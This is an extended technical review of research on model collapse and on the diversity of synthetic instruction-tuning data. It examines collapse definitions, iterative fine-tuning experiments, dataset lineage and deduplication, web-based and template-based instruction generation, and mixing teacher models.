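Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows model collapse because they define the term differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 publications and found eight definitions. Some require average error to rise by a large amount, by any amount, or without limit. Others concern changes in the output, such as shrinking variety, the loss of rare items or the appearance of invented ones. Another concerns whether additional data has become less useful.

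In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same chart as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

Even a single paper can mix definitions of collapse, as the bell-curve theorem by Shumailov and colleagues does. It states that the curve's width shrinks to zero and that its distance from the original, averaged over runs, grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the centre of the curve drifts away, not because rare values are lost. According to Suresh and colleagues, the centre eventually settles in any single run. The average keeps growing because a few runs settle very far from the start. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*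 (2025) therefore defines collapse by how likely a single run is to end up far from the truth, since developers cannot afford to train the same sequence of models many times.

The definition of collapse also affects how soon it would happen. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that in the resampling model, the number of rounds until only one item remains grows with dataset size. For datasets as large as those used in pretraining, the onset of total collapse would become noticeable only after trillions of models. But a task with one example can vanish in the first round of the same process, so total collapse is a poor measure of the risk to rare tasks.

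They forecast that as synthetic text accumulates on the internet, average error will not rise catastrophically, but models will lose some rare content. They cannot predict how much. This forecast is about pretraining. Post-training datasets are far smaller, so many kinds of task may have only a handful of examples.

### How post-training differs from the theory

The table compares the assumptions behind these results with the chain of mathematics datasets that runs from NuminaMath to Fast-Math.

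| Setting | Who writes the new data? | Is the writer stronger than the student? | Does the earlier data remain? | Does anyone check the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, theory | The previous model | No | No | No |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulation | The previous model | No | Yes | No |
| Dohmatob and colleagues, *Strong Model Collapse* | A source with consistent errors | Not specified | Yes, as part of a mixture | No |
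| Feng and colleagues | An already trained model | Usually not | The questions remain, with new answers | Yes |
| Mathematics chain | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Many questions remain, and the older files stay online | Yes, mostly by comparison with reference answers |

The mathematics chain differs from the replacement theory in every column. The most important difference is that DeepSeek-R1 did not learn from the datasets it helped to build. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that collapse depends on whether unstable sources feed into a model. A model that trains only on synthetic data does not collapse if that data comes from a stable source, such as a teacher that never changes.

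Suppose a teacher model uses a valid but unusual solution method in 0.1% of its answers. A dataset of 1,000 answers from that teacher has a 37% chance of missing the method entirely. Three independent datasets of this size have only about a 5% chance of all missing it, so merging them will probably include the method. In a closed loop, where each model learns only from the previous model's answers, the chance that the method has been lost after three rounds is 63%.

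Re-answering with a fixed teacher can still narrow the range of answers. The first round replaces the varied styles and mistakes of the old answers with the teacher's own, and later rounds with the same teacher change little.

Reinforcement learning is closer to a closed loop because the model learns from its own responses. But in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the questions usually come from a fixed dataset, and a program rewards only correct answers. The theory of training on verified answers therefore fits RLVR better than the theory of replacing original data with model outputs. This means accuracy is less likely to deteriorate steadily, but the model can still settle on fewer ways of reaching the right answer.

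The theory is less reassuring about chains of different teachers. DeepSeek-R1 did not change while builders used it, but the next teacher may have trained on text from earlier models, including answers in public datasets. Over several years, this could link many companies' models in an unplanned loop. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little research has examined the long-term effects of models training on each other's data.

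### Repeated rounds of instruction tuning

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to repeated post-training, described in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. They began with human-written questions and answers from reasoning datasets. In each round, the current model wrote new instructions, and the researchers added 500 of them to the training data. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on everything collected so far.

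The study compared several ways of writing the instructions. The simplest were Self-Instruct, which expands a small set of seed tasks, and few-shot synthesis, which imitates a few examples. The study also introduced a new method, KITE. The table shows each model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks after five rounds.

| Model | Initial model | Human data only | With Self-Instruct | With KITE |
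|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

Every model trained on Self-Instruct data scored only 0.3 to 0.5 points above its starting point. Luo and colleagues define collapse as a decline in performance on held-out questions, so this is not collapse. But training on the human data alone is a fairer baseline than the initial model, because every synthetic method also used that data. Compared with that baseline, adding the self-generated instructions lowered scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points.

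These differences are small, and there is some reason to doubt the figures. Luo and colleagues present them as averages over three runs, but all 35 of their MATH scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 500, which would be very unlikely for averages. The pattern is at least consistent across the five models.

The experiment's design also made collapse unlikely. The human data stayed in the training set, and every round started from the same initial model. An outside model, gpt-5-mini, checked the answers and corrected them where necessary, so the loop was closed only for questions. Luo and colleagues give Self-Instruct scores only for the fifth round, so readers cannot tell whether its effect was getting worse. They also do not report how varied the questions were in each round, and that variety could have shrunk even while scores on the four benchmarks stayed stable.

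### Stronger strengths and weaker weaknesses

Luo and colleagues argue that average scores hide a different kind of collapse, in which models get better at what they already do well and worse at what they do badly. After fine-tuning on accumulated data from few-shot synthesis, Llama-3-8B appeared stronger in some of its best GSM8K skills, such as handling data and money, but weaker in algebra and in questions about time and schedules. Its overall score after five rounds of this method was almost unchanged, at 77.97% compared with 78.32%, which is consistent with gains and losses cancelling out. The researchers describe similar patterns in science and competition mathematics.

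A model that writes its own questions could plausibly produce this effect. It may write more of the kinds of questions it handles well and fewer of the kinds it handles poorly, so its training data increasingly concentrates on its strengths.

The measurement is much less convincing than the explanation. A language model labelled each question with the skills needed to answer it. Luo and colleagues then used DINA, a method from educational testing, to estimate which skills the tested model had mastered. They assumed that a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time if it has mastered all the required skills and 10% of the time otherwise.

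With these settings, DINA can turn a tiny change in results into a large change in estimated skill. Suppose 100 questions all test a single skill, and the estimated chance that a model has mastered it starts at 50%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds of mastery by nine, and each wrong answer divides them by nine. A model that gets 49 questions right ends up with an estimate of 1%, while one that gets 51 right ends up with 99%. Most real questions involve several skills, which complicates the calculation, but the estimates are still just as sensitive. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that no experts validated the skill labels and that the estimates are a rough guide rather than calibrated measurements. Accuracy on each skill, measured over repeated training runs, would be better evidence of polarisation.

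### How KITE chooses new questions

KITE uses the estimated weaknesses to select which questions the model writes. It also makes the model use less likely words more often, by multiplying each candidate word's probability by its rank raised to the power of 0.75 and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. If three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, their new probabilities are about 45%, 38% and 17%.

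In KITE, the model writes 2,000 candidate questions per round and answers each one ten times. The method then measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to answers to which the model assigns higher probability. If all ten agree, the question is probably too easy or the model is confidently wrong. If they differ widely, the question may be too hard for the model. KITE therefore selects 500 questions from the middle 60% of this range.

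Models trained with KITE scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than those trained on human data alone. Over nine rounds of KITE with Llama-3.2-3B, scores on all four benchmarks rose every round, though the gains shrank. The researchers did not run the other methods for nine rounds, so this does not show that ordinary Self-Instruct would have failed.

Targeting weaknesses seems to be the most important component. The full method raised Llama-3-8B's average from 43.45% to 45.2%. Without targeting, the average was 43.2%, slightly below the initial score. Removing the change in word choice reduced it only to 44.9%.

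In a separate test, Luo and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on Wikipedia-style text that the model had generated at a high temperature. Its ability to predict real text worsened with every generation from the first to the fifth, but remained stable when they used KITE's word-choice and selection steps. Whether a model deteriorates over a given number of rounds can therefore depend on how its training text is generated and selected.

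### Continuing from the last model or starting afresh

Luo and colleagues returned to the same initial model each time, so changes to the model itself could not build up. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) instead continued training the same model through six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the team added a new portion of human text. By the last stage, human text made up about a sixth of the data.

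In that study, collapse was not reliably observable in fewer than six stages. The new human text may have slowed collapse, but it did not preserve the earlier text, which the model kept rewriting. A chain of public datasets rarely involves so many rounds of a model learning from its own rewriting.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches more directly. The researchers gave a model a persona or belief, fine-tuned each successive model on its predecessor's output, and checked whether the trait became stronger. With supervised fine-tuning, the trait mostly stayed the same or faded. In the rare cases where it grew, the model's writing generally became less coherent.

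In preference training, by contrast, traits could reliably become stronger when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own outputs. This amplification disappeared when they started each cycle from a fresh model. Repeated preference training of one model therefore seems riskier than repeatedly building SFT datasets for new ones. But Roe and colleagues tracked personas and beliefs, and a model could keep a stable personality while gradually losing the ability to handle rare tasks.

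## What widens the range of instructions again?

The best evidence for widening the range of instructions is for adding ones from outside existing datasets. In one comparison with a fixed teacher and a fixed number of examples, a model trained on a mixture of existing and web-based instructions did better than models trained on either kind alone. Going back to root datasets can recover lost instructions, but nobody has published a model trained on a collection built this way. Better prompting makes a generator repeat itself less. Adding teachers doesn't widen the range of instructions, because it changes only the answers.

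### Going back to root datasets

Filtering removes instructions from later datasets, but the earlier files usually stay online. Li and colleagues therefore took instructions only from root datasets, which come before any of the documented filters. They ranked the 212 roots in their lineage graph by how many other datasets draw on them and dropped any that no other dataset used. They also left out niche subjects and plain text such as Wikipedia. This left 31 datasets, the sources for their collection of 570,000 instructions.

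This selection partly defeats the purpose of widening the range of instructions. The procedure excludes the instructions most at risk of disappearing, which are those in niche subjects and in datasets that nobody builds on. Much of what it keeps comes from the most heavily reused sources, so people who train on popular derived datasets probably already have a lot of it.

Deduplication alone could explain why the collection's Vendi Score of 452 was slightly higher than OpenHermes-2.5's 438. Li and colleagues describe deduplicating their own collection but not the other eight datasets. A dataset of 100 unrelated instructions, half appearing ten times each and half appearing once, has a Vendi Score of 68. Removing the duplicates raises the score to 100 without adding any tasks. Deduplicating all nine datasets in the same way would have shown how much the root datasets contributed.

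Deduplication may be worth doing anyway. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* while developing WebR, a method for writing instructions from web pages. (They are not the team behind *Artificial Hivemind*.) They used MinHash with the same number of hash functions and similarity cutoff as Li and colleagues. Without deduplication, the average score of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model fell from 28.4 to 27.6 on instruction following and from 52.4 to 51.9 on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. These losses are small, and one of the individual scores did not change.

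Li and colleagues did not train a model on their collection, so its higher diversity score has no demonstrated benefit. A fair test would take equally large samples from the root collection and a deduplicated OpenHermes-2.5, have one teacher model answer the instructions in both, and train the same base model on each. Generating the answers would be the main expense.

### Checking for overlap before merging

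Lineage checks deal with the redundancy that comes from merging datasets with shared sources. Li and colleagues recommend looking up the ancestors of two datasets before combining them, and deduplicating immediately if both are needed. Comparing ancestors is fast, and it works even when rewriting has changed the text too much for text matching to find the overlap. Their lineage graph shows, for example, that OpenCodeReasoning draws on the programming problems in APPS both directly and through another collection, TACO. Almost 4% of OpenCodeReasoning's rows are exact duplicates.

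The graph does not show how much two datasets share, so a builder also has to count the shared items and work out how many new items each dataset would add to the other. Adding Light-R1-SFTData to OpenR1-Math-220k would bring in about 21,000 new items, while adding OpenR1-Math-220k to Light-R1-SFTData would bring in about 160,000. Li and colleagues advise against the second addition.

Such a count should compare only the instructions. An ordinary computer can hash a million questions in minutes, though detecting rewritten questions takes more work.

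Builders could spare each other most of this tracing by releasing each row of a dataset with its source, the type of derivation, and a permanent identifier for the original question. The next builder could then find every re-answered or rewritten version of that question without comparing any text. This would work only if the builders of earlier datasets in the chain kept their identifiers too.

Builders who find an overlap still have to decide whether to remove it. Repeating an instruction can help if its answers differ, as it did for Guha and colleagues. Li and colleagues did not compare models trained on merged datasets with and without lineage checks. The most certain benefit of these checks is that builders would know how many distinct questions they had.

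### Writing instructions from web documents

A model that writes questions without any source material keeps producing the same likely ones. Giving it a different web page each time pushes it towards a different subject. WebR uses web pages in two ways. For about two thirds of its data, a model writes a request to rework the page, such as summarising it in 200 words with headings, and the page and request together become the instruction. For the rest, the model writes a question that the page could answer, drafts an answer and then improves it using the page. Generating 100,000 examples with GPT-4o-mini cost $38.57.

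To compare these with existing instructions, Jiang and colleagues sampled 100,000 deduplicated instructions from older datasets and had GPT-4o-mini answer them too. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each set and on two combinations, averaging the results over five training runs.

| Instructions | Examples | Instruction following | Knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 100,000 | 31.3 | 51.7 |
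| WebR | 100,000 | 33.7 | 53.9 |
| Half of each | 100,000 | 35.6 | 55.1 |
| All of both | 200,000 | 36.4 | 55.9 |

The third row is the most informative. Replacing half of either set with instructions of the other kind improved the model without adding any examples, while doubling the total added less than a point on either average. This is fairly good evidence that a wider range of instructions helps, but it isn't conclusive, because WebR's instructions also differ in length and difficulty, and the web pages helped improve some of the answers. The improved answers seem to be a minor factor, since skipping that step lowered both averages by only about half a point.

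The benefit also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B did slightly worse with WebR than with existing instructions on most tests, whereas Qwen2.5-14B did better on all of them.

Starting from web pages does not guarantee good data. Jiang and colleagues applied three older methods to the same pages, using Llama 3 70B as the generator for all of them. Models trained on the resulting data averaged between 10.0 and 20.8 on instruction following, compared with 28.2 for WebR. Diversity scores did not explain such differences well. Magpie, a dataset whose instructions came from the same Llama model without any web pages, scored slightly higher on diversity than this version of WebR (0.92 against 0.91) but produced a worse model, at 24.2. The diversity measure was the average distance between pairs of instructions, which barely changes in large, varied datasets.

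### A billion instructions from templates

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) combined web documents with questions from real people on a far larger scale. They collected about 21.5 million queries from search engines, forums, chat logs and older instruction datasets. After filtering, a small model turned about 18 million of them into templates by replacing specific details with blanks. For instance, a request to convert one named file format to another became a template that fits any two formats.

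For each web document, the software looked for templates that could be filled in and answered using the document. A second small model filled in the blanks and assembled an answer, at least 80% of which had to be text from the document. To save computing time, the model marked where a passage began and ended instead of writing it out. A third model graded the results, and the pipeline kept those that scored at least four out of five.

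Applying this to one large web corpus produced about 1.08 billion instructions from 4.3 million templates. No template accounted for more than 0.09% of the total, though that limit still allows nearly a million instructions from one template. Patel and colleagues take these numbers as evidence of high diversity, but 4.3 million is not a count of distinct tasks, because two templates can be different wordings of the same task.

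More than three quarters of the 18 million templates were never used. Templates with many blanks are hard to match to a document, so the method probably loses some of the most complex requests. Patel and colleagues estimate that the number of templates in use grows with the number of documents to the power of 0.24, so doubling the documents would add only about 18% more templates. The estimate is rough, since their full formula gives less than half of the 4.3 million templates they used.

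The researchers trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on about 300 billion tokens of either the original documents or one of several synthetic versions. The last column gives the share of comparisons that the model trained on FineInstructions won against each of the others.

| Training data | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | Lost to FineInstructions on AlpacaEval |
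|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Generated questions and answers | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Mixture of synthetic tasks | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | – |

The gap was wider on a smaller corpus of 23 billion tokens, where FineInstructions scored 31.7 on MixEval, compared with 17.8 for the original documents and 19.8 for the best alternative.

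These results are for pretraining, where the models had to learn language and facts from the same data that taught them to answer questions, so the gains may not carry over to fine-tuning a model already pretrained on web text. The experiment also doesn't show how much the variety of templates mattered. FineInstructions also has a quality filter, questions that make sense without the source document, and answers quoted from that document, and any of these could have helped. Training on the same documents with 4,000 templates instead of 4.3 million would be a more direct test.

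### Using real people's prompts

Real users ask for things that a dataset builder or a model might never think of. WildChat, one of the largest public collections, has about a million conversations from people who used a free chatbot and agreed to share their data. FineInstructions also draws on what real users write. About half of its instructions come from templates based on GooAQ, a collection of search questions, and another 27% from Reddit. Only about 15% come from the two main collections of chatbot conversations, so it leans towards questions people look up rather than work they ask a chatbot to do.

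In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B re-answer about 247,000 WildChat conversations and added two smaller sets of questions, one for general knowledge and one for algebra. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on average over nine benchmarks after training on this mix than after training on the Tulu 3 mixture, which is about two and a half times as large. But the prompts may account for little of this improvement. When Feuer and Hegde used only WildChat conversations and varied which of six models wrote the answers, the trained model's AlpacaEval score ranged from 13.4 to 41.0, and was highest with answers from Qwen2.5-72B.

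Users' prompts come with problems that synthetic ones mostly avoid. WildChat contains violent, sexual and bigoted requests, and its safeguards may have missed some personal information. Because Feuer and Hegde kept the prompts unchanged, they require researchers to get approval before using the data. A collection also reflects whoever used a single service. Once it is public, other builders start generating new answers to its prompts, as Ichinose and colleagues did with LMSYS-Chat-1M. Keeping the range wide this way would require collecting new conversations periodically.

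### Steering a model away from repetition

Lingo and Chhajer designed Dynamic Context Evolution to reduce repetition across the batches a language model writes. The software stores an embedding of every accepted item and rejects any new item whose cosine similarity to a stored one is above 0.85. It also rewrites the prompt for each batch. The new prompt lists the ten latest items, five items from overcrowded areas, and the number of items in each category. It also includes one of four rotating suggestions, such as imagining how someone from another industry would approach the task. The model also estimates how likely another model would be to produce each item, and the software discards items with an estimate of 10% or more.

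With this method, none of the late items were near-duplicates of early ones, even among exam questions, where the rate had been 34%. This result was guaranteed, because the memory rejects exactly the pairs that the test counts as near-duplicates. Deduplication alone also brought the rate to zero.

The rejection rate is better evidence that changing the prompt helps. For exam questions, the memory rejected 15.5% of candidates when the prompt stayed the same and 8.1% when it changed with each batch. For packaging ideas from Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 30.1% to 11.0%. With gpt-5-mini, it hardly changed (5.7% to 5.0%).

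The filter for obvious ideas seems to have removed no ideas directly. In an unfiltered run, gpt-5-mini gave 852 of 1,000 packaging ideas an estimate of at least 10%. In the full method, the memory's rejections account for all 50 discarded ideas. The prompt called for ideas below 10%, so the model may have written less obvious ideas or just reported lower numbers. The second explanation is plausible because the model's estimates had almost no correlation with how typical an idea was (−0.065).

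It is also uncertain whether the accepted items cover a wider range. Over three runs, a clustering program found 17 or 18 groups of packaging ideas with the full method, compared with 2, 14 and 17 with the plain prompt. But when Lingo and Chhajer allowed smaller groups, the plain prompt averaged 33 groups and the full method averaged 20.

Lingo and Chhajer tested training value only with small classifiers, which learned to predict the category that the generator had given each item. With the number of categories fixed, the full method did slightly better than the plain prompt for packaging (19.3% against 17.1%) and writing prompts (14.2% against 13.2%), but far worse for exam questions (12.7% against 83.8%). The plain prompt left many more exam questions to train on, 355 compared with 54. The test also unfairly favored the plain prompt because each classifier was tested on held-out items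 from its own dataset, and a repetitive dataset has near-copies of its training items among the test items. These results don't show whether a language model would learn more from the steered data. KITE, which aims new questions at a model's estimated weaknesses, does have results from fine-tuned language models.

The method costs $0.50 to $0.60 per 1,000 candidates. A million candidates would cost roughly $500 to $600, but the memory would probably reject a growing share of them as it filled up.

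### Planning conversations before writing them

Long conversations can be repetitive in structure even when their topics vary. A model might write tutoring sessions about fifty different problems, but in every session the tutor explains, the student understands and the conversation ends. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) address this by having a small network first plan a sequence of moves, such as a question or an explanation, and a language model then write out the conversation.

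The planner is a generative flow network, which learns to produce each plan with a probability proportional to its reward. Here, plans are rewarded for resembling real conversations. If one plan has a reward of 3 and another a reward of 1, the planner should choose the first three times as often as the second, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would push it towards always choosing the first. Choosing plans in proportion to their reward counters the tendency of models to favour whatever is already most likely.

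Asthana and colleagues trained the planner on 2,500 real mathematics tutoring sessions and had GPT-5.6 Terra write the text. The method scored 0.57 on a 0-to-1 measure of how much of the range of real sessions the synthetic ones covered. A planner trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward scored 0.17, direct prompting 0.09, and held-out real sessions 0.96. The synthetic sessions were still easy to tell from real ones.

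The team also trained classifiers on the synthetic sessions and tested them on real ones, which is fairer than testing each on its own data. Classifiers predicting whether a student's confusion was resolved scored 0.65 when trained on the planned sessions, 0.50 when trained on directly prompted ones and 0.79 when trained on real ones. In detecting when a session drifted off topic, no classifier trained on synthetic data did much better than always guessing the more common outcome.

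This approach needs a collection of real conversations in which every turn has a label, and someone has to devise the labels for each new field. It is also meant only to match the variety in that collection. Asthana and colleagues leave fine-tuning language models on such conversations to future work.

### Adding more teachers

Having several teacher models answer the same prompts might make a student model's answers more varied, but it cannot add new instructions. To build WildChat-50M, Feuer and Hegde collected answers from 54 models to the prompts in WildChat, with over a million conversations per model. This took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors. WildChat-50M is more than 50 times as large as WildChat but has the same instructions.

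The dataset's prompts are fixed, so it is well suited to testing whether mixing teachers helps. Feuer and Hegde fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either 500,000 conversations from one teacher or about 250,000 from each of two.

| Teacher | AlpacaEval | IF-Eval | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 19.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.0 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Both | 18.6 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
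| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.7 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Both | 39.9 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Neither mixture had a higher average than the better of its two teachers. Feuer and Hegde conclude that builders should look for the best teacher instead of combining several. Two pairs of teachers and one student are a narrow basis for that advice, but *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports a similar result for a reasoning model. Mixing reasoning traces from several teachers led to lower scores than using the best single teacher. It also raised the entropy of the model's output, meaning that probability was spread more evenly over the possible next words. The model's developers suspect that the teachers' reasoning styles conflicted.

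Students readily pick up their teacher's style. Across 80 answers, Qwen2.5-72B used bold text 741 times and Llama 3.3 70B used it 406 times. Their students, which shared a base model, used it 808 and 331 times, respectively. An unfamiliar style may also be harder to learn from. The Qwen2-7B base model averaged 0.43 after training on answers from its own chat version and 0.39 after training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) also finds that teachers from distant model families often give worse results, and that larger teachers are not reliably better.

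Using different teachers for different tasks may work better than blending them. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained three copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the same way, each on a different teacher's outputs. One student scored highest on summarization, with 75.1. The runner-up, with 71.0, scored highest on classification, with 66.3 against 55.3 and 57.8 for the other two. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) also argues that no teacher is best in every subject, but warns that mixing their reasoning unfiltered could amplify false statements.

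Feuer and Hegde's benchmarks measure how good an answer is, so they cannot show whether a student with two teachers answers the same request in more ways. The Olmo 3 results give some reason to doubt that it does, since the line that later learned from broader sources ended up about as narrow as the other. Researchers could test this more cleanly with WildChat-50M by training one group of students on a single teacher's answers and another on answers from ten teachers, with identical prompts, and then asking each student the same open question 50 times.
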